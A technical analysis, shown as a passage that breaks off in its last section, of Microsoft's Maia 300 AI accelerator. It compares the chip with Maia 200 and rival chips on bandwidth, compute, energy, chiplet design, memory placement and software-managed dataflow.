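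The power figures are also a little uncertain. Schilling's *Microsoft Maia 300* gives 1 kilowatt for the new chip, which is probably the 950 watts rounded up. For Maia 200, Microsoft's launch post and its August paper both give 750 watts, but a Microsoft comparison table that heise's *Microsoft Azure* reproduces gives an estimate of 880. Peddie's statement that Maia 300 has roughly twice the bandwidth per watt fits 750 watts better. If Maia 300 draws 950 watts, the improvement is a factor of 2.03 with 750 watts for Maia 200 and 2.4 with 880.

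These figures cover only the accelerators. A full Maia 300 rack draws about 1.7 kilowatts per accelerator, according to Peddie, because it also powers host processors, switches and other equipment.

If the peak is 13.8 petaFLOPS, FP4 compute per watt rises by only 7 per cent, or by 2 per cent if the chip draws a full kilowatt. That is a very small gain for a newer manufacturing process. Microsoft seems to have used most of the process's energy savings for moving data. If the peak were 6.9 petaFLOPS, compute per watt would have fallen by almost half, which is another reason to doubt that figure.

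Peak compute counts only multiplications and additions, so it doesn't reflect the new instructions that Peddie reports in Maia 300's vector engine. They are for converting numbers between formats and for softmax, the calculation in attention that turns sums into shares. Softmax needs an exponential for every pair of tokens that attention compares. With a long prompt, computing these exponentials, rather than fetching data, can hold up a chip's multipliers. Maia 300 may therefore speed up attention in prefill by more than 36 per cent, but the specifications don't show how much more.

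### What the lower ratio does to speed

Decode is much faster for the dense model with 70 billion 4-bit weights. With a single user and almost no text in the cache, the time to read the weights falls from 5 milliseconds to 1.9. The arithmetic for one token takes only 10 microseconds at 13.8 petaFLOPS or 20 at 6.9, so whichever figure is right, compute has little effect on decode speed here.

The same is true of 32 users with 32,768 tokens of context each. Reading from memory in each decode step takes 11.5 milliseconds instead of 30. Even with a peak of 6.9 petaFLOPS, Maia 300 would need only about 1 millisecond for the arithmetic.

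Maia 300's larger memory adds to the gain. After storing the weights, it has room for 47 such conversations, compared with 33 on Maia 200. It can read its entire memory in 16 milliseconds, so it could serve all 47 within a target of 20 milliseconds per token. Maia 200 could meet that target for only 19. Under the target, Maia 300 would produce about 2,900 tokens per second and Maia 200 about 970, so output would triple with 2.57 times the bandwidth.

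Prefill gains far less. A prompt of 32,768 tokens requires about 6 quadrillion operations, a quarter of them for attention. At peak FP4 speed, this takes 0.59 seconds on Maia 200. Maia 300 would take 0.43 seconds at 13.8 petaFLOPS or 0.87 at 6.9. If compute had grown as much as bandwidth, prefill would take 0.23 seconds, so a user with a long document waits at least 0.2 seconds longer for the first token than with a chip that kept Maia 200's ratio of compute to bandwidth. Such a chip might not have fitted into the same package or power budget.

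These prefill times are lower limits. They double if the chip does its arithmetic in FP8 to preserve accuracy. Splitting the work across several chips would shorten them.

The difference looks smaller against the longest first-token target that Microsoft gives, 4 seconds. In that time, a single Maia 200 could process a prompt of at most 130,000 tokens, while a Maia 300 could process 159,000 with the higher peak and 101,000 with the lower one.

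The next table compares the two chips' best possible speeds, applying the roofline rule to each part of the work separately. The two compressed attention rows cover only attention, not a whole decode step.

| Work | Speed-up over Maia 200 at 13.8 petaFLOPS | Speed-up at 6.9 petaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 request, almost empty cache | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Decode, 32 conversations of 32,768 tokens | 2.6 | 2.6 |
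| Decode, 362 conversations of 1,000 tokens | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek's compressed attention, FP8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| The same with three guessed tokens | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Prefill of 32,768 tokens | 1.4 | 0.7 |

At 13.8 petaFLOPS, Maia 300 runs no workload slower than Maia 200 does, but at 6.9 petaFLOPS, prefill and compressed attention with speculative decoding would each take almost 50% longer.

In the third row, Maia 200 takes 5 milliseconds to read the weights and 5 milliseconds to multiply by them. Maia 300 takes 1.9 milliseconds to read them but 3.7 to multiply by them, so part of its extra bandwidth goes unused. Cache reads still benefit fully from the extra bandwidth, so the batch as a whole runs almost twice as fast.

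A lower ratio of compute to bandwidth also makes the multipliers easier to keep busy. On Maia 300, multiplying the weights takes as long as reading them at about 192 requests, compared with 362 on Maia 200. For the mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts per layer, the required batch falls from about 5,800 tokens to 3,100. Few services could gather 5,800 tokens without making users wait, so much of Maia 200's peak compute would probably go unused on such models, and little is lost by giving it up.

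Memory bandwidth usually limits decode speed, but compressed attention is the exception. DeepSeek's version performs 484 operations per byte, which leaves it memory-bound on Maia 200 but exceeds Maia 300's estimated FP8 ratio of 383, so compute would limit it on the new chip even without speculative decoding.

In practice, compute may be less of a limit. In Microsoft's FP8 tests, Maia 200 reached 96 per cent of its peak compute and 56 per cent of its peak bandwidth. If Maia 300 did the same, its effective ratio would be about 660 operations per byte, and this attention would be memory-bound again. Microsoft could also compute attention in a 4-bit format, as Ni and colleagues did on Nvidia's Rubin, which would double the peak compute.

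### Long prompts and short answers

Most requests need both phases, so the overall gain depends on the length of the answer. The following estimate assumes that chips are always busy, decode runs with as many conversations as memory can hold, and every prompt has 32,768 tokens. It divides the time of each decode step by the number of users who share it and adds the result to the prefill time.

| Tokens in the answer | Maia 200 | Maia 300 at 13.8 petaFLOPS | Maia 300 at 6.9 petaFLOPS |
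|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 s | 0.47 s | 0.90 s |
| 500 | 1.05 s | 0.60 s | 1.04 s |
| 2,000 | 2.43 s | 1.11 s | 1.55 s |

These figures are the seconds of one chip's time that each request takes, which determines how many requests a given number of chips can serve. With 13.8 petaFLOPS, Maia 300 serves about 1.5 times as many requests as Maia 200 when answers have 100 tokens, and 2.2 times as many when they have 2,000. With 6.9 petaFLOPS, it would serve more requests than Maia 200 only when answers are longer than about 480 tokens.

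Of the uses Microsoft intends for the chip, reasoning gets almost the full benefit of the bandwidth, because the model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Summarising a long report in a paragraph benefits least.

Agents can fall anywhere in between. An agent that reads many files and writes a few short commands resembles the summary. But it also sends much the same history with every call, so a server that keeps the KV cache between calls has to process only the new tokens. With 30,000 tokens in the cache and 2,000 new ones, prefill takes less than a tenth of the time it would take for the full prompt. How well the chip suits agents therefore depends partly on whether the server has room to keep their caches.

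Maia 300 looks less favourable for prefill when measured by energy. If both chips draw their full rated power, the 32,768-token prompt takes about 440 joules on Maia 200 and 410 on Maia 300, a saving of only 7 per cent. Each token of the answer takes 0.69 joules on Maia 200 and 0.32 on Maia 300. Where electricity limits the size of a data centre, replacing Maia 200 with Maia 300 would more than double decode capacity but increase prefill capacity only slightly. Since the two phases can run on different servers, Microsoft could leave some prefill to older chips or GPUs, though it has announced no such plan.

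### Rival chips

Ratios from different companies are comparable only if they use the same number format and exclude sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero. Sparsity lets a maker advertise a higher peak than the chip reaches on ordinary (dense) data. Nvidia rates Rubin at 50 petaFLOPS in FP4 for inference and 35 for training. The higher figure relies on a feature that compresses data as the chip runs, so 35 is the better match for Maia 300's 13.8.

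The compute figures for Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium 3 come from Microsoft's comparison table, as heise reproduces it. Google gives the TPU v7's bandwidth as 7.4 terabytes per second, and Amazon gives the Trainium 3's as 4.9.

| | Memory bandwidth | Peak FP8 | Peak FP4 | Operations per byte, FP8 | Operations per byte, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 7 TB/s | 5.1 petaFLOPS | 10.1 petaFLOPS | 725 | 1,449 |
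| Microsoft Maia 300 (likely) | 18 TB/s | 6.9 petaFLOPS | 13.8 petaFLOPS | 383 | 767 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 22 TB/s | 17.5 petaFLOPS | 35 petaFLOPS | 795 | 1,591 |
| Google TPU v7 | 7.4 TB/s | 4.6 petaFLOPS | – | 624 | – |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | 4.9 TB/s | 2.5 petaFLOPS | 2.5 petaFLOPS | 514 | 514 |

Ni and colleagues put Rubin's FP8 ratio at 911, not 795. A bandwidth of about 19 terabytes per second would give 911, so they may have used a lower figure than the 22 in the table. Either way, Rubin's ratio is more than twice Maia 300's.

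In FP8, Maia 300 has the lowest ratio of compute to bandwidth of the five chips. In FP4, Trainium 3 has a lower ratio than Maia 300 because it runs FP4 no faster than FP8. On Trainium 3, 4-bit weights therefore save memory and bandwidth but don't speed up arithmetic. Maia 300's emphasis on bandwidth is less unusual than a comparison with Nvidia alone suggests. However, TPU v7 and Trainium 3 are older designs, and Maia 300 will have newer competitors by the time it enters production in 2027.

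Rubin is the closest match to Maia 300 in memory. Deutscher notes that both have 288 gigabytes and that Maia 300 has about 20 per cent less bandwidth. Rubin has 2.5 times the FP4 compute. In the running example, Rubin could read the weights in 1.6 milliseconds, compared with 1.9 for Maia 300, and process the long prompt in 0.17 seconds, compared with 0.43. For a request with that prompt and a 500-token answer, Rubin would need about half as much chip time.

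Nvidia's Rubin also uses about twice as much power as Maia 300. Press reports put Rubin at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, depending on how the operator configures it. On those figures, Maia 300 has 1.5 to 2 times as much bandwidth per watt, and Rubin has 5 to 34 per cent more FP4 compute per watt. The request with a 500-token answer would use about 570 joules on Maia 300 and 560 to 710 on Rubin. With a 2,000-token answer, Maia 300 would use 19 to 37 per cent less energy than Rubin, but Rubin could use less with a 100-token answer.

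These estimates leave out the rest of the rack and assume both chips reach their advertised peaks. Maia 300's advantage depends on bandwidth, which is harder to use fully than arithmetic, as the measurements on Maia 200 and the H100 showed. If Maia 300 reached only half of its bandwidth while Rubin reached most of its own, Rubin would use less energy even for long answers.

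## Why the processor is divided into chiplets

Maia 200 has one large processor die, while Maia 300 spreads the same functions over several smaller dies, or chiplets, which share a package and work as one chip. Peddie comes closest to giving Microsoft's reasons when he writes that some of these dies are "tuned for bandwidth, connectivity, and cost". The rest of the explanation is inferred from how manufacturers make and price chips.

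### The parts of the package

The description by Deutscher adds up to fifteen parts, seven of them logic dies and eight of them memory.

| Part | Number | Function | Manufacturing process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute chiplet | 4 | Arithmetic, with SRAM beside it | TSMC N2P (2 nm) |
| HBM4 stack | 8 | Main memory, 36 GB each | Memory makers' own |
| Chiplet for data in and out | 2 | Traffic between the package and the rest of the system | Probably 3 nm |
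| Device control chiplet | 1 | Power supply to the other parts, telemetry | Possibly 3 nm |

The 3-nanometre figure seems to come from Reuters alone. HardverFokusz attributes it to Reuters, and the Korean report 정 (2026), *MS, 엔비디아 의존 줄인다⋯자체 AI 칩 '마이아 300' 공개*, also draws on Reuters. The most detailed account is in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, whose article *微軟計劃明年部署逾100萬顆新晶片支持內部AI服務* reports that the other chiplets use the cheaper 3-nanometre process for tasks such as moving data from the processor to the rest of the system. This matches the two chiplets that Deutscher describes for data input and output, but it doesn't establish which process the device control chiplet uses.

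The memory controllers are harder to place. A memory controller turns the processor's requests into commands for the memory chips and puts them in an efficient order. Peddie writes that these circuits, too, are on separate dies, but Deutscher mentions no die for them. The two accounts could fit together in several ways:

- The two chiplets for data in and out may also contain the memory controllers. This is the simplest reading of Peddie. Each chiplet would then handle four stacks, and the stacks would have to be next to it, whereas Deutscher describes them as flanking the compute chiplets.
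- The controllers may be inside the memory stacks. Every HBM stack has a logic die at the bottom, and memory makers have begun to offer customers their own versions of it. This would fit Deutscher's layout, but the makers planned most such custom dies for HBM4's successor, so they may have come too late for Maia 300.
- The compute chiplets may rest on larger dies that contain the controllers, in which case Deutscher's list is incomplete.

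AMD used the last arrangement before Microsoft did, and has for years kept memory and input-output circuits off its most expensive silicon. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI300 Taming the Hype AI Performance* describes a base die of about 370 square millimetres with two HBM controllers and 64 megabytes of cache, to which AMD bonds its compute dies. In the later MI350, AMD moved the compute dies to a 3-nanometre process but kept the base dies on a 6-nanometre one. TweakTown's *AMD details Instinct MI350* attributes this to the older process's good yields and low price. The newer MI455X also has separate input-output dies beside the base dies, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*.

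### The largest die a machine can print

A lithography machine prints circuits by projecting a pattern onto a silicon wafer, one rectangle at a time. The largest rectangle is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. A die normally cannot be larger than this, because circuits that continue from one exposure into the next are difficult to align. NAND Research estimates Maia 200's die at 836 square millimetres, 97 per cent of the limit.

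Maia 300 would probably not have fitted on a single die. Its likely peak compute is 1.36 times that of Maia 200, while TSMC has advertised only about 15 per cent more transistors per unit of area for its first 2-nanometre process than for a 3-nanometre one. If everything on Maia 200's 836-square-millimetre die grew in proportion to peak compute, Maia 300 would need 836 × 1.36 / 1.15, or about 990 square millimetres. This estimate is probably too low, because the circuits that connect to memory hardly shrink and Maia 300 needs many more of them.

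The limit explains why Microsoft needed more than one die, but two would have been enough. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin GPUs each join two very large dies. 信報財經新聞 contrasts Maia 300 with Nvidia's usual single large compute chip, which describes Nvidia's older GPUs better than its current ones. Microsoft differs from Nvidia mainly in using more, and presumably smaller, compute dies.

### Defects and spare cores

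Smaller dies waste less silicon. Dust and flaws in the process leave defects scattered over a wafer, and a single defect can ruin a die. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

At an illustrative density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, which is not a figure for N2P, a die of 8 square centimetres has a yield of exp(−0.8), or 45 per cent, while a die of 2 square centimetres has a yield of exp(−0.2), or 82 per cent. Small dies also fit a round wafer better, so they waste less of its edge.

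| | One die of 8 cm² | Four dies of 2 cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on a 300 mm wafer | 65 | 306 |
| Yield | 45% | 82% |
| Complete processors per wafer | 29 | 62 |
| Complete processors if spare cores absorb three quarters of the defects | 53 | 72 |

The gain in yield depends on testing the dies before assembly. If Microsoft picked four untested dies at random, the chance that all four worked would be 0.82 to the fourth power, which is 45 per cent again. Testing first lets the factory discard a bad die and still use the other three.

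The last row of the table is probably more realistic. Designers of large chips include spare cores and switch off the faulty ones. NAND Research estimates that Maia 200 has 96 cores, about 88 of which are used in production chips. A defect in a core then has little effect, and only a defect in the remaining circuits ruins the die. If those circuits take up a quarter of the area, the yield of the large die rises to 82 per cent and that of the small one to 95 per cent. Chiplets then give about a third more processors per wafer, instead of twice as many.

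A new process tends to have more defects at first, and in *Microsoft Maia 300 leads 2nm race, TSMC's US strategy shifts*, Chang (2026) counts Microsoft among the early users of TSMC's 2-nanometre technology. If the defect density were twice as high and there were no spare cores, the yield would be 20 per cent for the large die and 67 per cent for the small one. Small dies therefore also protect Microsoft if N2P improves more slowly than planned.

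Dividing the chip may also save design work. If the four compute chiplets are identical, engineers have to design and check only one. Microsoft could also improve the compute chiplets in the next generation and keep the other dies. SemiAnalysis describes how AMD has used this kind of flexibility to combine the same base die with either GPU or general-purpose processor cores.

### Memory needs edge, not area

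The shape of the dies affects memory bandwidth. The wires between a processor and an HBM stack have to be very short, so the stack has to be right beside the die, with the interface circuits along that side. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a many-chiplet processor for reasoning models, points out that memory bandwidth therefore grows with a die's perimeter rather than its area. Doubling a die's width and height gives four times the room for multipliers but only twice the room for memory connections. Dies near the size limit have the least edge relative to their area.

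An HBM3e stack, the type in Maia 200, is about 11 millimetres wide. The long side of a full-sized die measures 33 millimetres, so three stacks fit along each of the two long sides, leaving the short sides for connections to other chips. That makes six stacks, the number NAND Research gives for Maia 200. Adding a seventh and an eighth to a die of that shape would have been hard.

To attach more memory, the designers had to spread the silicon out as well as divide it. Four square dies of 2 square centimetres each have 226 millimetres of edge in total, twice as much as one square die of the same combined area. But if they form a larger square, half of that edge faces the other dies, and the outside measures 113 millimetres, the same as for the single die. In a row, the four dies would be 57 millimetres long, with room for at least four memory stacks on each long side. Microsoft's dies probably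 have other dimensions, but the same geometry applies to them.

Putting the memory interface on a separate die frees space along the compute chiplet's edge, because a link between two dies can carry much more data per millimetre of edge than a link to memory. UCIe, an industry standard for such links, allows up to about 0.66 terabytes per second per millimetre in each direction. At that rate, the data from one of Maia 300's memory stacks would need about 3.4 millimetres of the compute chiplet's edge instead of 11 or more. Microsoft may use a different link, but other high-density links between dies offer a similar advantage.

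Interface circuits also gain little from the newest process. They have to drive signals through wires outside the die, and much of their size depends on the spacing of the contacts, which doesn't shrink with the transistors. On N2P, they would take up nearly as much area as on a 3-nanometre process, and each square millimetre would cost more. This is probably what Peddie means by "cost".

Some companies avoid the edge problem by using SRAM as the main memory. *RPU* names Groq and Cerebras, and Cerebras makes each processor out of an entire wafer. Because SRAM stores so little per square millimetre, a model with 70 billion weights needs four of Cerebras's wafers or hundreds of Groq's processors. One Maia 300 has enough HBM to store the same weights twice, even at 16 bits each.

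### Where the 18 terabytes per second come from

Maia 300's eight HBM4 stacks deliver 18 terabytes per second in total, or 2.25 terabytes per second each. Each stack has 2,048 data wires, twice as many as earlier generations. At eight bits per byte, each wire carries about 8.8 gigabits per second.

*Maia 100* lists four stacks for Microsoft's first accelerator, so readers can follow the same figures over three generations.

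| | Maia 100 | Maia 200 | Maia 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | HBM2E | HBM3e | HBM4 |
| Stacks | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Capacity per stack | 16 GB | 36 GB | 36 GB |
| Bandwidth per stack | 0.45 TB/s | 1.17 TB/s | 2.25 TB/s |
| Data wires per stack | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Speed of each wire | 3.5 Gb/s | 9.1 Gb/s | 8.8 Gb/s |

Maia 300 has 2.57 times the memory bandwidth of Maia 200 because it has 1.33 times as many stacks and each stack has 1.93 times the bandwidth. If Microsoft had kept six stacks and switched to HBM4, it would have reached 13.5 terabytes per second, whereas eight of the old stacks would have reached 9.3. Most of the gain therefore came from the new type of memory, which any company can buy, and the rest from the layout of the package.

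Each wire became slightly slower, so all of the increase in bandwidth per stack comes from having twice as many wires. The whole package has 16,384 data wires to memory instead of 6,144. This worsens the shortage of edge space, because each stack needs twice as many contacts along roughly the same width.

The capacity per stack did not change, so the extra 72 gigabytes come from the two additional stacks. AMD's MI350 also has eight stacks and 288 gigabytes, but it uses HBM3e and reaches 8 terabytes per second, according to TweakTown, less than half of Maia 300's bandwidth.

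Microsoft could have run the memory faster. Nvidia's Rubin gets 22 terabytes per second from eight HBM4 stacks, or about 10.7 gigabits per second on each wire. The original HBM4 standard provides for 8 gigabits per second, which Maia 300 exceeds by about 10 per cent and Rubin by about a third. A lower speed uses less power and makes the interface easier to design. It may also let Microsoft buy stacks that are too slow for Nvidia, which would matter if memory is scarce, but no report confirms this.

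### What the division costs

Moving data between dies takes energy. At 18 terabytes, or 144 trillion bits, per second, every picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per bit adds 144 watts. Good links between dies need perhaps half a picojoule per bit. If all data from memory crossed one such link, it would use about 72 watts, or 8 per cent of the package's 950. The extra power used because the processor is divided is lower than this, since long wires across a single large die would use energy too. Moving data across several dies uses more energy, which is one reason for each compute chiplet to use the nearest memory stacks where possible.

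Each crossing also adds a few nanoseconds, which is small compared with the hundred or so that a memory read takes. Decode reads weights in a predictable order, so the chip can request them early.

Assembly and testing are more serious problems. A factory has to test each die before it goes into a package, using contacts a few hundredths of a millimetre apart, and it can't fully test the links between dies until the dies are in place. If attaching each part succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a package with fifteen parts works 86 per cent of the time. If the Maia 300 had one processor die and the same eight memory stacks, the figure would be 91 per cent. A failed package can also waste all its good memory stacks.

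This changes the economics, because memory costs much more than compute silicon. Suppose a finished 2-nanometre wafer costs 30,000 dollars and an HBM4 stack costs 500. Press reports in late 2025 suggested roughly these prices, though Microsoft's contracts are confidential and memory may be more expensive now. With spare cores, as in the last row of the yield table, the four compute chiplets would cost about 420 dollars and the single large die about 570. The memory would cost 4,000 dollars in both cases. After losses in assembly, a working package would cost about 5,140 dollars with chiplets and 5,000 with the single die.

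These sums leave out the smaller dies and the packaging, so if anything they understate the cost of the chiplet version. But without spare cores, the chiplet version would be about 300 dollars cheaper. Since either design could be cheaper, yield is a fairly weak reason for Microsoft's choice. The size limit and the need for die edge are stronger reasons, because even perfect yield would not have fit this much compute and memory bandwidth on one die.

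Large packages also take up limited factory capacity. The dies and stacks in such a package usually share a layer of very fine wiring, which manufacturers often also make on wafers. If a Maia 300's parts cover 2,500 square millimetres, one wafer provides this layer for only about 20 packages, while one wafer of compute chiplets is enough for 62 to 72. Launch coverage doesn't seem to name the packaging technology Microsoft chose. AMD uses TSMC's CoWoS-L for the MI455X. The main alternative is Intel's EMIB-T, which Chang says has a yield problem.

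Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026) reports that Microsoft may deploy more than a million Maia 300 chips in 2027. Two months earlier, Abdullahi's *Microsoft Plans Maia 300 AI Chip Push Against Nvidia* (2026) reported that the company was seeking TSMC capacity for more than 300,000. Microsoft may have secured more capacity since then, or the million may be an upper limit, as the word "potentially" in the Reuters story suggests.

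A million packages would need 8 million HBM4 stacks, worth $4 billion at the assumed price. Few companies can supply them. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* notes that in the previous generation, Micron became the third major supplier in a market that SK hynix and Samsung had dominated. All three also sell to Microsoft's competitors. If HBM4 runs short, Microsoft can't easily substitute older memory, because its interface has a different number of wires.

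### How many multipliers the bandwidth displaced

At the assumed prices, the two additional memory stacks cost as much as nearly ten compute chiplets, so on price alone it would be better to add compute chiplets. This may be partly why so many accelerators have more multipliers than they can keep busy during decode. But extra compute chiplets would also need area in the package, edge space for their links and, above all, power.

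A rough power budget shows how tight the competition is. It is based on the assumptions that reading HBM takes 4 picojoules per bit on Maia 200 and 3 on Maia 300, since newer memory is usually more efficient, and that the official power figures cover the whole package.

| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the package | 750 W | 950 W |
| Memory at full bandwidth | 224 W | 432 W |
| Left for everything else | 526 W | 518 W |

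The additional 200 watts would go entirely to memory, leaving the multipliers with about the same power as before. TSMC has advertised that its first 2-nanometre process uses 25 to 30 per cent less power than a 3-nanometre one at the same speed. With those savings, the same power would support 33 to 43 per cent more arithmetic, and Maia 300's likely gain of 36 per cent falls within that range.

The match is partly luck, because nobody outside Microsoft and its suppliers knows the real energy per bit. If both chips used 4 picojoules per bit, Maia 300 would have only 374 watts left at full bandwidth, too little for its likely peak compute unless the chiplets are far more efficient than TSMC's figures suggest. But a chip rarely runs its memory and multipliers at full speed at the same time, so designers can let the two share some of the power.

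If Microsoft had kept Maia 200's bandwidth of 7 terabytes per second but used the newer memory, reading it would take 168 watts of the same power budget and leave 782 watts for everything else. If compute rose in proportion to the available power, the chip could have reached about 21 petaFLOPS in FP4 instead of 13.8, provided the package had room for 50% more multipliers. On these assumptions, Microsoft gave up about 7 petaFLOPS for an extra 11 terabytes per second.

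## How data is placed so that the bandwidth can be used

Maia 300 reaches 18 terabytes per second only when all eight memory stacks deliver data at full speed, so software has to request data well before the multipliers need it. If a read takes 100 nanoseconds, 1.8 megabytes must be in transit at every moment, compared with 0.7 megabytes on Maia 200. The chip also needs space to store the data when it arrives, preferably close to the multipliers that will use it.

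### Near and distant memory

Maia 200's memory is uniform, so software can treat all of its HBM alike. Peddie reports that Maia 300's memory is non-uniform. Deutscher explains that a compute chiplet exchanges data faster with a nearby stack than with one at the other end of the package, but launch coverage gives no figures for the difference. If the stacks are evenly distributed, each of the four compute chiplets has two nearby, which together provide 72 gigabytes of capacity and 4.5 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

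Chips with uniform memory usually spread consecutive addresses over all the stacks, which keeps every stack busy without effort by the programmer. On Maia 300, this would send three quarters of each chiplet's reads to stacks beside other chiplets, and the links between the dies would have to carry up to 13.5 terabytes per second, so it is better for software to choose the stack.

A matrix from one layer of Llama 3 70B, the running example, shows how much this can matter. It turns a list of 8,192 numbers into a list of 28,672 and takes up 117 megabytes at 4 bits per weight. Each chiplet computes a quarter of the outputs, so it needs a quarter of the weights, or 29 megabytes. The figures in the table are based on an assumption that a chiplet can send and receive 2.25 terabytes per second over its links, half the speed of its own stacks. The real link speed may be quite different.

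| Where the weights are | Stacks in use | Weights that cross between chiplets | Time to read the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each quarter beside the chiplet that uses it | 8 | None | 6.5 µs |
| Each quarter beside a different chiplet | 8 | 117 MB | 13 µs |
| The whole matrix beside one chiplet | 2 | 88 MB | 39 µs |

If the whole matrix were stored beside one chiplet, infinitely fast links would cut the time only to 26 microseconds, because only two of the eight memory stacks would supply data. With good placement, the chiplets still have to share the list of inputs, but for 32 users this is only about 0.3 megabytes.

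This model's KV cache also divides evenly among the chiplets. Each layer has eight key-value heads, so each chiplet can store two of them and compute attention for the 16 query heads that use them. DeepSeek's compressed attention is harder to divide because all the query heads share one list of numbers per token. Software could give each chiplet a quarter of the tokens and combine the results afterwards, or give each chiplet whole conversations.

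Conversations differ in length, so assigning whole conversations to chiplets makes the load uneven. A step ends only when the slowest chiplet has finished. If one chiplet's stacks hold 30 per cent of the data to be read instead of 25, the step takes 20 per cent longer, and the effective bandwidth of the package falls from 18 to 15 terabytes per second.

Mixture-of-experts models have a similar problem when many tokens go to experts on the same chiplet. Splitting every expert across all four chiplets would balance the load, but each chiplet would read smaller pieces, and small reads tend to use bandwidth poorly.

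Prefill is much less sensitive to placement. In the worst case in the table, reading takes six times as long as it should, so reading all the weights of the example model would take 12 milliseconds instead of 2. The arithmetic for the long prompt takes at least 430 milliseconds.

### From HBM to the multipliers

Once data is in HBM, it still has to reach the multipliers. Microsoft's method is software-defined dataflow, in which software plans every copy between memories. According to Peddie, Microsoft introduced this with Maia 200 and uses it again in Maia 300, with one set of circuits for control and another for moving and processing data. The details that follow are known only for Maia 200.

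According to Microsoft's August paper, the chip's basic unit is a tile. Each tile contains a tensor unit for multiplying matrices, a vector processor for other calculations, a small control processor, an engine that copies data, and SRAM, 3 megabytes of which hold the tensor unit's data. Nine or ten tiles form a cluster, which has its own copy engines and a larger SRAM that all its tiles share. The chip has four clusters and therefore 36 to 40 tiles, far fewer than the 96 cores that NAND Research estimated. If each tile uses 3 of the chip's 272 megabytes of SRAM, at most about 40 megabytes are left for each cluster.

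A block of weights passes through these parts as follows:

1. A control program, which runs slightly ahead of the arithmetic, puts instructions into the queues of the copy engines and tensor units.
2. One of the cluster's copy engines reads the block from HBM into the cluster's SRAM. If several clusters need the same block, the chip can read it once and send it to all of them.
3. When the copy is complete, the engine increments a semaphore, a counter that other units can wait for. A tile's copy engine then moves part of the block into the tile's SRAM and, if necessary, converts it to another number format on the way.
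4. The tensor unit starts once its semaphores show that both the weights and the activations have arrived. In one clock cycle, it multiplies a 32-by-64 block of FP4 numbers by a 64-by-32 block, which takes 65,536 multiplications and as many additions.
5. The tensor unit increments two more semaphores. One lets the copy engine overwrite the used weights with the next block, and the other lets the vector processor start on the result.

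Each instruction can wait for up to two semaphores and signal up to two others, so long chains of work run without further intervention from the control program. Semaphore signals and other control messages travel on a separate network, so large copies can't delay them. A tile's SRAM can hold enough work for more than 700 cycles, or 350 nanoseconds at 2 gigahertz, so the tensor unit can continue while the next block is being transferred.

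In decode, the tensor units have to wait for HBM. With 32 requests in the batch, a tensor unit finishes with a block of weights in one cycle, so 36 tiles could use 74 terabytes of weights per second, ten times what HBM supplies. The SRAM could keep up, as Signal65's *Azure Maia 200* (2026) puts its bandwidth at 80 terabytes per second. The software's main task in decode is therefore to keep HBM busy rather than the multipliers.

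Deutscher says Maia 300 keeps data in SRAM where possible. This applies more to intermediate results, especially in prefill, because SRAM is too small to replace many of the HBM reads in decode.

For a prompt of 32,768 tokens, attention in each layer produces about 34 billion sums, one for each query head and pair of tokens. At one byte each, writing them to HBM and reading them back would move 69 gigabytes per layer, or 5.5 terabytes for the whole model. On Maia 300, these transfers would take 0.3 seconds, while all the arithmetic would take at least 0.43 seconds. Dighe and Levin write that programs for Maia 200 keep such partial results in the tiles' SRAM as much as possible.

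Pauses in reading from HBM are harder to avoid. HBM is idle whenever the copy engines have no instruction or nowhere to put the data, for example while a layer waits for results from another chip. If HBM were idle for 10 microseconds in each of the 80 layers, a token would take 0.8 milliseconds longer on either chip. For a single user with almost no text in the cache, Maia 200 would then need 5.8 milliseconds per token instead of 5, and Maia 300 would need 2.7 instead of 1.9. This would reduce Maia 300's speed from 2.6 times that of Maia 200 to 2.1 times. Fetching the next layer's weights during the pause would recover the time, but only while SRAM has room. Maia 200 can read from HBM for 39 microseconds before its entire SRAM is full.

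### Comparison with a GPU

A GPU relies more on hardware to hide memory delays. The hardware fills the GPU's SRAM caches automatically, typically discarding the data that has gone unused for longest. The GPU also runs thousands of threads, which are small streams of instructions, and when one group of threads has to wait for data, it switches to another. A programmer can therefore get reasonable speed without knowing when each piece of data will arrive.

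During decode, a dense model uses each weight once per step and reads tens of gigabytes of other data before using that weight again. A cache that keeps recently used data would therefore fill with weights and discard them before their next use.

Microsoft argues that software can place data better than caches can because most of a language model's reads are known in advance. The sizes of the matrices are fixed, and the operations run in the same order for every token. Caches also need extra circuits to record what they contain. According to research that Microsoft cites, these circuits add 30 to 35 per cent to area and energy and 10 to 15 per cent to delay.

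Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, because the experts needed aren't known until the router chooses them. On Maia 200, the vector processor evaluates the router's result and passes it to the control processor in the same tile, which then starts copies that the program has already prepared. With large batches, software might not need to wait for the router. In the earlier example, 32 tokens used about 112 of 128 experts, so starting to read all 128 before the router finishes would waste little bandwidth.

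The benefit of replacing caches with software-managed memory is hard to estimate. Microsoft cites an experiment by Marinelli and colleagues in which scientific programs ran 13 per cent faster on average after programmers made this change. Language models are more predictable than many scientific programs and may gain more. Microsoft says Maia 200 outperforms comparable GPUs in matrix multiplication, but it deliberately gives no direct comparison.

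The two designs have also become more similar. Nvidia's GPUs have long had some SRAM that programmers can manage, and since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, also an engine for copying blocks of data. Expert programmers already reserve some threads for copying and others for arithmetic. Microsoft mainly objects that Nvidia's copy engine interacts with the thread system in complicated ways, and that Nvidia had to redesign its matrix instructions for the next generation, which made older code incompatible.

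### What the Maia 200 tests show

The chip's memory-bound matrix multiplications reached little more than half of peak bandwidth, and details in Microsoft's paper make this result less encouraging for decode. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a conference talk, describes the matrix results as very close to the theoretical maximum, but that is true only of the compute-bound multiplications.

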